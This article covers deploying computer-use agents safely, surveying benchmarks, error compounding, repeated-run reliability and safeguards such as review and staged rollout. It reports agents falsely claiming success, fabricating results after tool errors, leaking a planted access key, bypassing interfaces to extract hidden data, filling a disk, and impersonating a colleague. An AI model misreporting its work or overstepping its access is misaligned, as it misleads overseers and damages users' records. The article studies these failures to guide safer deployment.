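# Deploying computer-use agents safely: task limits, script testing and human review

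## What computer-use agents do and what deploying one involves

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating ordinary software through its interface. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, receives pictures of the screen and replies with clicks, keystrokes and sometimes commands or short programs. The approach suits software that can't be automated any other way, such as the old record systems that many clinics and accounting departments still run. As of December 2026, these agents complete most short tasks but fail more than half of the long, multi-step jobs on the main public test, so anyone who deploys one has to plan for failed runs.

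Deployment means connecting the agent to real accounts and records. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of the field, describe how a chatbot's mistake usually remains text, while the same mistake in live software can delete a file or leak a secret.

### The agent loop

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the XLANG Lab and its collaborators, is a fixed set of test tasks with automatic scoring. One task is to file an expense claim for an employee who attended a conference and gave a talk at Stanford. The receipts are in an email inbox and the charges appear in a bank account. A written policy explains how to fill in the company's expense portal, and an earlier claim contains the employee number. The agent has to combine this information, attach the evidence and submit the claim.

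*Computer use tool*, Anthropic's technical guide to this feature of its Claude models, describes computer use as a loop. The customer's program sends the request to the model, which replies with one or more actions (each a step), such as taking a screenshot, clicking at a given point or typing a string. The program, not the model, performs these actions and returns the results, normally with a fresh screenshot, which the model uses to choose its next actions. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting an action or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

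The loop therefore ends when the model outputs no further actions, whether or not the job is done. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking the result, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot and assess the outcome after every step.

One recorded attempt at the expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0* took 493 steps. By step 9 the agent had scrolled to the policy's list of account codes, such as 10120 for conference airfare. At step 102 it opened a receipt for four nights' lodging at $461.50 a night, plus a service fee and taxes; the correct amount to claim was the total, $2,353.99. It found the employee number in the earlier claim at step 139 and compared the receipts with bank charges at step 249. At step 274 it wrote a short program to assemble three attachments, and at step 492 it submitted the claim.

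A job like this is a workflow, a set of dependent steps that often spans several applications. If the agent misread an amount at step 102, the error would end up in the claim even if the agent performed every later click perfectly.

The agent also works from incomplete information. A screenshot shows only part of the situation and can go out of date before the next click. In the expense task, for example, a new email can arrive midway and change what the claim should contain. Chen and colleagues write the agent's behaviour as a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c), in which the agent selects action aₜ at step t based on its internal state hₜ, its current observation oₜ, the user's goal g and the constraints c. They also separate the action that a model selects from the permission that the system exercises. Clicking "Next" and clicking "Submit" take the same mouse action, but the second files a claim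 in the employee's name.

Benchmark runs take place in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer environment where changes cannot affect live systems. The inbox, bank and portal in the expense task are imitations, so no money moves. People also use "sandbox" more loosely for any isolated machine on which an agent runs. Such a machine protects its host computer, but if the agent logs in to the company's real portal from it, the expense claim it submits is real.

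### Three ways to automate the claim

The agent described so far is a live agent, meaning that a model makes a new choice at each turn. The conventional alternative is robotic process automation (RPA), in which a fixed program operates the same interfaces by preset rules. An RPA program for expenses might open each email with a certain subject line, copy the figure beside the word "Total" and paste it into a certain field. *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) contrasts the detailed rules RPA needs with the plain-language instructions an agent accepts. In the paper's small trial, RPA ran faster but took longer to build. RPA is also known to be vulnerable to interface changes. If the portal moves a field, the program may stop or paste the figure into the wrong place.

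A generated script combines the two. A language model writes the program, which performs the workflow the same way on each run. *AutoRPA* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces such scripts from the recorded runs of a live agent. One model turns the recorded actions, which contain fixed values, into a more general procedure. Another combines several recordings into a reusable function. The system then tests the function, has the live agent take over where it fails, and repairs the code. On similar tasks, the finished functions used 82 to 96 percent fewer tokens, the units of text by which providers charge for a model's work.

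An agent that writes code is still a live agent, rather than a generated script, if the model decides after each result what to run next. In its developer guide to computer use, OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate the interface by writing short pieces of code as it goes. *CUAWright* (2026) describes a live agent that handled the same expense claim this way. It wrote an 18-line program to open emails and a 12-line program to search the bank account, called the model 167 times over about 117 minutes, and scored 0.88 out of 1.

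A person can read a generated script and test it on old claims before it handles a new one. Testing a live agent beforehand is less reliable because it may treat tomorrow's claim differently from today's, even if the two look alike. But a mistake in a script repeats on every claim that meets the same conditions, so one wrong account code can cause errors throughout a month's batch.

### Success, visible failure and silent failure

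A run succeeds if it leaves things as the user wanted them. Benchmarks usually check this with a program that inspects the machine's final state. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this method on shorter tasks. A visible failure gives some sign that the run went wrong, such as the agent reporting that it cannot find a receipt, the script stopping with an error, or the run hitting its time limit. A silent failure ends with a wrong result and no error message or warning.

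The recorded expense run failed silently. The portal accepted the claim and issued a report number, so an employee who saw only the confirmation page would have had no reason to look further. But the run scored only 0.76, because the claim had errors in the location used for the daily allowance and was missing some images from its attachments.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured one form of this in customer service: an agent tells the customer that it has completed an action when the database shows otherwise. Of 9,876 recorded runs, 1,730 failed. The agents claimed success in 45 percent of the failures on airline tasks and 47 percent on retail tasks, but in only 3 percent on telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. The difference suggests that an independent check exposes failures, although, as Advani acknowledges,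 one such domain cannot establish the cause. These agents called databases directly, so the percentages may not carry over to agents that click through screens.

Silent failures can begin early in a run. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) examined what agents do when a tool returns an error or faulty data. Between 6 and 26 percent of these runs ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. The fabrication arose when the agent first received bad data and accepted it, before retrying anything. In the expense example, a bank search might return an incomplete list of charges. If the agent treats that list as complete, the claim will be missing charges even if every later step looks orderly.

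### Failing and doing harm

A failed run can be harmless. If the agent freezes halfway through filling in the expense form and the portal has saved nothing, the employee loses a few minutes and can start again.

*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 28 Windows workflows, including tasks in patient records and payroll software, and started each run on a fresh virtual machine. It then compared the agent's own report with the actual state of the files, records and returned values, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows the results for four of the agents when they worked from instructions written by experts.

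| Agent | Finished correctly | Did not finish, no unwanted changes | Reported success, result wrong | Did not finish, unwanted changes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 7.1% |

GPT-5.4 damaged nothing, but it finished only one of 28 workflows. Claude Opus 4.6 finished 22 and falsely reported success on three. Each agent attempted each workflow only once under these instructions, and newer models have since replaced several of them, so the figures are weak evidence of which product is safer today. They do show that an agent's completion rate and its rate of damaging failures can vary independently.

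In one run, an agent added a new dental patient, reported success and returned a plausible record, but the database contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of the specified 1234567890. A run that stops without changing anything only needs to be repeated, but here someone would have to discover the error and then correct the record, possibly after an insurer had rejected a bill.

A run can also earn full marks and still do harm. In another *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent completed a machine-learning project, uploaded it to a code repository and scored 1.0. One of the uploaded files contained a fake secret access key that the test's designers had planted. The agent had displayed a file of credentials at step 36, described them as not relevant and carried on. A separate safety check found the leak, but the main score did not count it. The equivalent for expenses would be a claim with every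 amount correct but a private bank statement attached, which anyone approving the claim could open.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for runs that reach the correct end state but break a mandatory rule in the process. By Advani's account, that research found procedural violations in 27 to 78 percent of the runs that a customer-service benchmark had counted as successes. A completion score can therefore hide many violations, though the range doesn't measure harm, because some of the violations may have hurt nobody.

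### What safety depends on

The completion rate alone, then, cannot settle whether a deployment is safe. The more exact question is whether an organisation can arrange the work so that the agent's errors cost little enough to accept, while the agent still finishes enough to be worth running. An error here means any unwanted result, including a leak during a run that otherwise succeeded. Four things matter: how often errors happen, what each one costs, whether anyone notices in time, and whether anyone can undo the damage. A simple formula puts them together:

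Expected loss per run = p × [n × u × r + (1 − n × u) × c]

In this formula, p is the chance that a run contains an error, and c is the cost of an error that is not undone. n is the chance that someone notices the error in time, u is the chance that they can then undo it, and r is the cost of undoing it. The formula multiplies n by u because an error costs less only if someone notices it and can undo it.

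In an invented example, an agent makes an error on one expense claim in five. An uncorrected error costs $500, and a correction costs $20. If staff notice half of the errors and can reverse 80 percent of those, the expected loss is about $62 a claim. Halving the agent's error rate would reduce this to about $31. If the original agent could only save drafts, and a person checking each draft caught 90 percent of the errors while all of them were still reversible, the loss would fall to about $14, before the cost of the checker's time. With other figures, the more accurate agent could reduce the loss more. An average is also a poor guide to rare, very large losses, which need their own limits.

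Each part of a deployment affects different terms. Measuring reliability estimates p but does not lower it. The choice of first tasks affects nearly all of the terms. For example, a claim for one train ticket takes fewer steps than a claim for a conference trip, involves less money, and is usually easier to correct. Testing a generated script lowers p by exposing faults before the script handles a live claim.

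Limits on what the agent can reach reduce c, and backups or a drafts-only rule raise u. OpenAI advises developers to isolate the browser or machine, restrict the sites and actions available, and require confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse. It also advises them to check the actual outcome instead of relying on the model's final answer, and this check raises n. Anthropic advises against using Claude without human oversight for work that demands perfect precision or involves sensitive user information. These recommendations come from companies that sell the models, and how much protection each measure gives has to be tested separately.

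Human review affects n, and the gain depends on the catch rate, which is the share of errors in reviewed claims that the reviewer notices and stops. A review policy determines which claims are reviewed. Expanding in stages controls the number of runs. The first stage can be a shadow run, in which the agent prepares claims that staff are also preparing by hand and the organisation only compares the results. Dealing with a wrong amount then takes only the time needed to compare two forms. Later stages let through small numbers of the agent's own claims, which caps the total loss while the estimate of p is still rough.

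## How often agents complete short and long workflows

Public benchmarks give a rough first estimate of p, the chance that a run contains an error. The estimate depends heavily on the length of the job. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completes 83 percent of desktop tasks that typically take a person about two minutes, and between 31 and 44 percent of workflows that typically take a person more than an hour and a half, depending on who ran the test.

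### Short tasks

When the original OSWorld benchmark appeared in 2024, agents were far behind people even on brief jobs. People completed 72.36 percent of its 369 tasks, while the best agent completed about 12 percent (Cristescu, Park and colleagues, *UI-CUBE*, 2025).

Agents have since passed that human score. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the results that the OSWorld team maintains for OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. As of August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0 percent and Claude Opus 5 had scored 83.4 percent. A system from Intelligence Indeed, which can also write code, had scored 90.2 percent. A year earlier, OpenAI's specialised computer-use model had scored about 31 percent. Most of these scores come from a single run through the tasks, and the human score comes from the original version, so small differences mean little.

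The average OSWorld task takes an agent about 30 steps, and most tasks involve only one or two applications. Strong models now score so close together that the test is a poor guide to how they perform on longer work. Claude Opus 4.8 and the newer Opus 5 both score about 83 percent, but Opus 5 completes many more long workflows.

### Workflows that take more than an hour

*OSWorld 2.0*, the source of the expense claim described earlier, contains 108 workflows. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and about 70 percent take more than an hour. Workflows have about 27 checks on average. Programs carry out most of the checks, but a language model judges things like the wording of an email, and its judgments account for 11.5 percent of the total score.

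Some workflows leave out a fact that only the user knows. The agent can ask a simulated user, a language model that answers from a fixed set of facts. In others, as in the expense claim, a new message changes the job while the agent is working. Six tasks test whether the agent asks the user, and ten change midway. Far more tasks require the agent to combine several sources (46), work out something nobody has stated (43) or keep track of many items (43).

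A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90 percent of the tasks, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own work. The tasks therefore resemble professional work, but they are not a sample of any particular company's workload.

The benchmark has two main scores, which the research group Epoch AI explains in its listing. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which every check passes. The partial score is the average share of checks that pass per task, including tasks the agent doesn't finish.

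In the June 2026 paper, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a binary completion rate of 20.6 percent and a partial score of 54.8 percent. On 5 December 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard with a binary completion rate of 44.33 percent and a partial score of 77.67 percent. The leaderboard is hosted by Snorkel AI, a data company and partner in the benchmark.

The top entry needs some caution because the leaderboard has two results for Opus 5 at each effort setting, and the lower one at the maximum setting is only 31.43 percent. Steel.dev, a site that tracks published scores, identifies the lower result as Snorkel AI's own run, but the leaderboard has no explanation of the higher one, 44.33 percent. A single run through all 108 tasks could not produce exactly that score, since 48 completed tasks would make 44.44 percent, so the entry may leave out some tasks or average several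 runs.

Developers often change the test conditions when they evaluate their own models. Anthropic changed both the tasks and the grading when it tested Claude Fable 5.1, according to a footnote in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The software company Vellum lists the resulting binary completion as 41.7 percent. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra only on the tasks that work without internet access, and its announcement gives a partial score but no binary completion. Google used the same subset for Gemini 4 Argon and reported the best of three runs. The benchmark also has a June and an August release, which differ in tasks and grading.

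| Model | Conditions | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Leaderboard, higher entry | 44.33% | 77.67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI's run | 31.43% | 68.31% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's run, modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Leaderboard | 39.25% | 69.56% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta's run, August release | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's run, offline tasks only | Not given | 72.6% |
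| Gemini 4 Argon | Google's best of three runs, offline tasks only | Not given | 69.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark authors' run, June release | 20.6% | 54.8% |

On 5 December the leaderboard had no entry for any GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable model, so it doesn't show how often the newest systems finish tasks under the official settings. As a rough guess, GPT-6 Astra might finish about a third of the tasks, based on two other systems with partial scores of about 73 percent. Opus 5 at its second-highest effort setting finished 33 percent, and Sai, an agent from the company Simular, finished 28 percent. However, the offline tasks may be easier or harder than the full set.

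Failed attempts also cost money. In the June paper, Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per finished workflow. Simular says Sai costs $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per finished workflow. These figures don't include the cost of finding and correcting the failures.

### Why partial scores are so much higher

A task counts as complete only if it passes every check, but the agent still gets partial credit for the checks it passes. The expense claim with the wrong location and missing images still scored 0.76.

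The two averages also show how far the unfinished tasks got. Every finished task contributes 100 percent to the partial score, so for the top leaderboard entry the remaining tasks must average:

(77.67 − 44.33) ÷ (100 − 44.33) ≈ 60 percent

The same calculation gives 43 percent for Opus 4.8 in June, so the typical unfinished workflow has improved but is still far from complete. An agent with a partial score of 60 percent can save a person less than 60 percent of the work, because the person first has to find out which parts are wrong and may have to redo later parts that depended on them.

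An agent can have a higher partial score than another and still finish fewer tasks. In the paper, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5 versus 48.9 percent) but finished fewer of the tasks (13.0 versus 18.2 percent). Binary completion is therefore the first measure to check for anyone who needs completed jobs.

Completion also fell as workflows got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24 percent of workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison finished more than 10 percent of those that take about two and a half hours, or any that take more than 163 minutes. Short tasks were often difficult too. Among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, agents averaged a partial score above 0.7 on only 11 percent and below 0.3 on 44 percent. Many of the difficult ones required quick reactions or a careful look at an image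 or video. Human working time alone is therefore a poor guide for choosing first tasks.

### How long runs go wrong

*OSWorld 2.0* also examines recorded runs to see why they failed. The agents could generally click, type and write code well enough, but they had trouble keeping track of the whole job.

The agents dropped constraints that the instructions stated plainly, such as a required file format or a naming rule. The paper attributes some of this to memory. An agent often keeps what it has learned only in a compressed summary of its own reasoning, so details from early in the run are lost by the time it produces the final file.

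The agents also missed updates. In one task, the agent fills in a purchase-order workbook while colleagues send chat messages. One message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed a colleague's approval of one purchase.

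Agents often carried on when information was missing. One task involves an application for the DS-2019, a form that exchange visitors to the United States need for their visa. The financial evidence is incomplete, and the agent should ask the user for the rest. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway.

In many runs, the agent finished without properly checking its result. One agent had to build a 3D model of a bracket from an engineering drawing, and its model looked reasonable but had the wrong geometry. Other agents noticed a problem but submitted the work without fixing it.

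Timing caused a different kind of failure. On a hotel booking page, a promotional pop-up kept moving while the agent decided where to click, so its click missed the close button.

The paper also sorts each agent's activity into categories, in blocks of five steps. Error recovery and repair made up less than 7 percent of activity in every model, and checking results made up about 10 percent on average. The paper concludes that more self-monitoring and repair would bring large gains. This is plausible but untested, since agents can't repair mistakes they haven't noticed.

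*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 122 genuine failures from five other benchmarks. It attributed 39 percent to poor checking or ignored feedback, 35 percent to poor planning, and only 14 percent to execution errors, such as clicking the wrong control. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen still showed "No Results". The two AI models that made the initial classifications agreed only moderately on the causes, so the exact shares are uncertain.

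These findings come from models older than Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Developers say they have since reduced several of the same faults. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at taking in new requirements without losing track of the original task. The higher completion scores are consistent with these accounts.

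### Side effects and shortcuts

*OSWorld 2.0* also reports a separate safety audit, which found the leaked access key described earlier. The paper also examines 216 runs, one attempt at each task by GPT-5.5 and one by Opus 4.7. The agent bypassed the interface a user would see in about 33 percent of these runs and extracted hidden data from an application in about 14 percent.

These figures count methods, and many of the shortcuts may have done no damage, but some were plainly risky. One agent saw that the computer had only about 398 MB of free disk space, then downloaded 372 MB of audio files and filled the disk. Another repeatedly forced an office program to close and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

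More recently, OpenAI tested several models on computer-use tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra caused bad outcomes in 2.4 percent of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 11.5 percent and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.0 percent. OpenAI designed the test itself and chose unusually difficult cases, so the rates do not predict what would happen in an ordinary office, but they suggest that such behaviour varies widely between models.

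### Business software and professional work

Agents can fail at workflows that take people only a few minutes. UI-CUBE, a benchmark from the automation company UiPath, has 136 simple tasks, such as choosing a date or sorting a table, and 90 complex ones, which include copying data between sources and working in imitations of Salesforce, SAP and other business systems. The complex tasks took people about two and a half minutes on average. Cristescu and colleagues tested five agents from 2025, which completed 67 to 85 percent of the simple tasks but only 9 to 19 percent of the complex ones.

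People completed 97.9 percent of the simple tasks and 61.2 percent of the complex ones. The second figure probably underestimates how many complex tasks experienced staff would complete. The participants had never used the applications, and some tasks required them to type answers in a strict data format where a stray character could count as an error.

Claude Computer Use 4.0 completed 89.0 percent of the simple tasks at a resolution of 1024 × 768 but only 37.5 percent on a 4K screen. Newer models may do better, but this result is a good reason to test an agent on the display settings it will use at work. UiPath, which sells automation software, came first with its own agent, running on GPT-5.

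*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers a wider range of occupations, with over 1,000 tasks across 55 fields that more than 250 industry experts helped develop. In the original paper, the average pass rate across many systems was less than 1 percent on the hardest tier. The best models score much higher on the benchmark as a whole, with OpenAI reporting 59.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On a later version of the test, Snorkel AI's site ranks the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first with 47.5 percent. The two versions are not directly comparable, so the lower score does not show that the newer model is worse.

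The benchmark is also an imperfect measure of computer use. Only 34 percent of its public tasks name graphical software as the main tool, and agents can do much of the rest with commands, files and code.

### When the score itself is wrong

An automatic check can reject correct work, and some tasks are impossible. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3 percent of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7 percent of the runs the agent had done the task correctly, and in 4.7 percent the task was broken. One OSWorld task required the agent to show the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. In another benchmark, an agent correctly listed five books and was still marked as failing. With only 150 runs reviewed, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 10 to 22 percent.

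If 10.7 percent of the top *OSWorld 2.0* entry's recorded failures were actually successes, its binary completion rate would rise from 44 to about 50 percent. This is only an illustration, because Dong and colleagues did not audit that benchmark, and its designers had already looked for correct solutions that their checks would reject.

The audit covered only recorded failures, so it did not look for failed runs wrongly recorded as passes. Correcting any such errors would lower the score. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. A check that tests only the stops along the way will also accept a driving route. An organisation that runs its own trial should therefore have a person inspect some of the passes as well as the failures.

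### Is computer use largely solved?

The evidence for "largely solved" comes mainly from short tasks. Agents have scored above 80 percent on OSWorld-Verified, so they can be expected to handle most brief, self-contained jobs in familiar software. OpenAI's announcement gives similar examples: filling out online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar.

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues the opposite, with examples such as filing taxes through a government portal. In July, the company, which is developing a rival type of agent, cited the 20.6 percent result on *OSWorld 2.0*. It argued that larger models and more computation were a dead end because agents avoid the interface instead of learning to use it. For example, to book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code and sent the reservation directly to the server.

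The scores since July count against the "dead end" prediction. Snorkel AI's lower result for Opus 5 is about 50% higher than the figure Steelman Labs cited, and the higher entry is more than double that figure. The objection about shortcuts still matters, because a benchmark may give full marks for a booking that skipped the website's normal forms. In a live system, those forms may contain a warning or confirmation that the organisation relies on.

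Results on either kind of benchmark may not carry over to a particular organisation's work. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people set their own tasks and judged the results. The best of the 12 agents, all now superseded, completed about 52 percent of tasks correctly, and the ranking differed from OSWorld's. For example, CoAct-1, an agent that combines clicking with code, scored 56 percent on OSWorld-Verified to Claude Sonnet 4's 44 percent, with 50 steps each. On the users' own tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 52 percent and CoAct-1 42 percent, although CoAct-1 had only 110 votes.

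## How errors add up over steps and repeated runs

A long workflow gives an agent many chances to go wrong, so a small error rate per step can become a large one per job. Suppose that each step goes right with probability q, whatever happened before it. The chance that two steps in a row go right is q × q, the chance for three is q × q × q, and for a workflow of N steps:

Chance of finishing correctly = qᴺ

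The p in the earlier loss formula, the chance that a run contains an error, is then 1 − qᴺ.

An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right would finish about 74 percent of 30-step tasks but only 5 percent of 300-step tasks. If it got 99.9 percent of steps right, it would finish 74 percent of the 300-step tasks. To finish 95 percent of them, it would need to get about 99.98 percent of steps right, or make one error in roughly 5,800 steps.

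Results for Claude Opus 4.8 allow a rough check of the formula. The model completed 83 percent of OSWorld's tasks, which take roughly 30 steps, implying a 99.4 percent success rate per step. In *OSWorld 2.0*, it averaged about 190 steps per workflow when it took one action at a time. At the same success rate per step, the formula predicts that it would finish about 32 percent of those workflows, but it finished 18.5 percent. Steps in the long workflows are probably harder, since they involve more specialised software and more details to remember.

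### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that one wrong step ruins the job, that errors are independent and that every step carries the same risk. None of these assumptions holds in real work. For example, an agent can close a menu it opened by mistake, but it may not be able to correct a claim it submitted with the wrong amount.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula directly and found that it greatly underestimates success. In this benchmark, from the software company Postman, agents send requests to imitation web services instead of clicking through screens. The same subtasks appear singly and in chains of up to 20. Across 19 models, agents passed 93 percent of the single subtasks. Multiplying the separate pass rates predicts success on 41 percent of the 20-subtask chains, but the agents passed 74 percent. These chain figures leave out two groups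 of chains in which no model passed many of the tasks; including them lowers the observed rate to 61 percent.

Part of the gap comes from the grading. A chain passes if its final result and the earlier results that later work depends on are right, so an agent can make some other mistakes and still pass. Wan and colleagues also think that a model that handles the early part of a job is more likely to handle the rest.

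Of 219 failed runs on the 20-subtask chains, 169 left the web services in the correct state but returned a wrong or incomplete final answer. Two of the nine simulated settings accounted for 167 of those 169. A company with similar work would gain more from fixing the final answer in two kinds of job than from slightly improving every step.

Errors can also cause further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on a long series of simple lookups and additions, and found that a model made more mistakes when its earlier mistakes were still in its context, the text it reads before each reply. Keeping only the most recent turns in context helped, but this works only if the job doesn't depend on older information. Telling the model to check itself did not fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reported that the effect disappeared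 when models reasoned at length before answering, so it may be weaker in current agents, which usually reason this way.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the original error. In most of the sample, the error typically entered about 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the failures, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind the problem. A language model did the tracing, and no human checked its consistency. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover and succeed.

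One reported run shows how much a single step can matter. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Nearly all of those turns were harmless, and getting them right could not have saved the job.

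### How success falls with task length

The number of steps in a task depends on the agent, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. For the same model to succeed 80 percent of the time, tasks had to be four to six times shorter.

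Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a version of the simple formula fits METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve. It assumes an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. The agent's success rate therefore has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of all 70-minute tasks would complete 90 percent of 10-minute tasks, but would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about one minute.

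Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The analyst Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, and for every model the estimated failure rate fell as a task went on. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the half-life predicts, and worse on very short ones. Estimates for high reliability are especially uncertain, since two curves that fit the data about equally well give task lengths for 99 percent success that differ by a factor of 20.

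Zhao (2026) objects in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves cannot show whether an agent becomes safer as it works. Suppose half of all tasks carry a high risk of failure per minute and half a low one. Agents complete many short tasks of both kinds, but nearly all the long tasks they complete are low-risk, so the overall curve flattens even though the risk within each task never changes.

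Zhao also ran four experiments with two openly available models on tasks where a program could check each step. The models were less accurate on the same first steps when they were asked for twice as many steps in total. A long job may therefore be harder from the start, so testing its parts separately could make an agent look more reliable than it is.

The *OSWorld 2.0* results also fit the half-life rule badly. GPT-5.5 completed 24 percent of workflows under 45 minutes, so the rule predicts no more than about 6 percent for those of 90 to 137 minutes, which are at least twice as long. It completed 17 percent of them, though the sample was small (four of 24 tasks).

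### Pass@k and Pass^k

Repeated runs of the same task can separate a difficult task from an unlucky run. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in S of R test runs, the usual estimates for that task are:

Pass@k = 1 − C(R − S, k) ÷ C(R, k)

Pass^k = C(S, k) ÷ C(R, k)

C(R, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from R. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. In an invented example, an agent attempts three expense claims four times each, which gives six possible pairs of runs per claim. The agent succeeds twice on one of the claims, a hotel bill, so only one of the six pairs contains two successes and one contains two failures.

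| Claim | Successful runs | Pass@2 | Pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train ticket | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Hotel bill | 2 of 4 | 83% | 17% |
| Conference trip | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 61% | 39% |

If every claim had an independent 50 percent chance of success on each run, Pass@2 would be 75 percent and Pass^2 would be 25 percent. The two measures are closer here because most of the failures came from one claim.

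Pass@k suits tasks such as drafting a chart, where someone can pick the good result and safely discard the rest. It is misleading for an agent that files claims, because each failed attempt may leave a wrong claim behind. The choice of measure can also change which model looks best. In *APIFlow-Bench*, the 19 models ranged only from 85 to 92 percent on Pass@5, but from 42 to 86 percent on Pass^5.

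A low Pass^k can mean that an agent can't do the tasks or that it does them erratically. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the two by comparing the variation between runs with the most variation possible at the agent's average success rate.

### The same task, run again

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on computer use, from repeated runs of OSWorld's short tasks. An agent running on GPT-5 solved about 78 percent of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36 percent every time. It succeeded in some runs and failed in others on roughly 42 percent of tasks, so a single successful demonstration does not show whether the agent can solve a task reliably.

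Most of the study used three runs per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2 percent of runs overall and solved 61.2 percent of tasks in all three. If every run had carried the same independent risk of failure, it would have solved only about 35 percent of tasks (0.702³) in all three. GPT-5 solved 45.4 percent in all three, compared with a predicted 19 percent, and Kimi K2.5 solved 35.7 percent, compared with a predicted 13 percent.

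Failures concentrate in particular tasks. Outside the 61.2 percent of tasks that it always solved, Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in only about 23 percent of its runs. An organisation that tests each kind of task separately has a good chance of finding work that the agent does dependably, even if the agent's overall average is poor. Three successes on a task are still weak evidence that the agent is dependable at it, since an agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time will pass all three runs about a third of the time.

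Other data also show failures concentrated in particular tasks. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's tests in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60 percent expected if runs were independent. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual interface controls, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5 percent of tasks in each of two rounds. The outcome changed on 17.3 percent of the tasks, but the gains and losses cancelled out. If every task had carried the same, independent risk of failure, about half of the outcomes would have changed. The average can therefore stay the same even when a task that worked last week has stopped working.

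These studies repeat one task with the same files and instructions. In an office, each hotel claim has a different receipt and perhaps a different currency. Repeating one claim measures how much the agent's results vary on that claim, but a useful trial also has to include many different claims of the same kind.

### What makes runs more consistent

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. The table shows the share of tasks that each of the three stronger models solved in all three runs.

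| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Told only "try again" after a failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Told what was wrong after a failure | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
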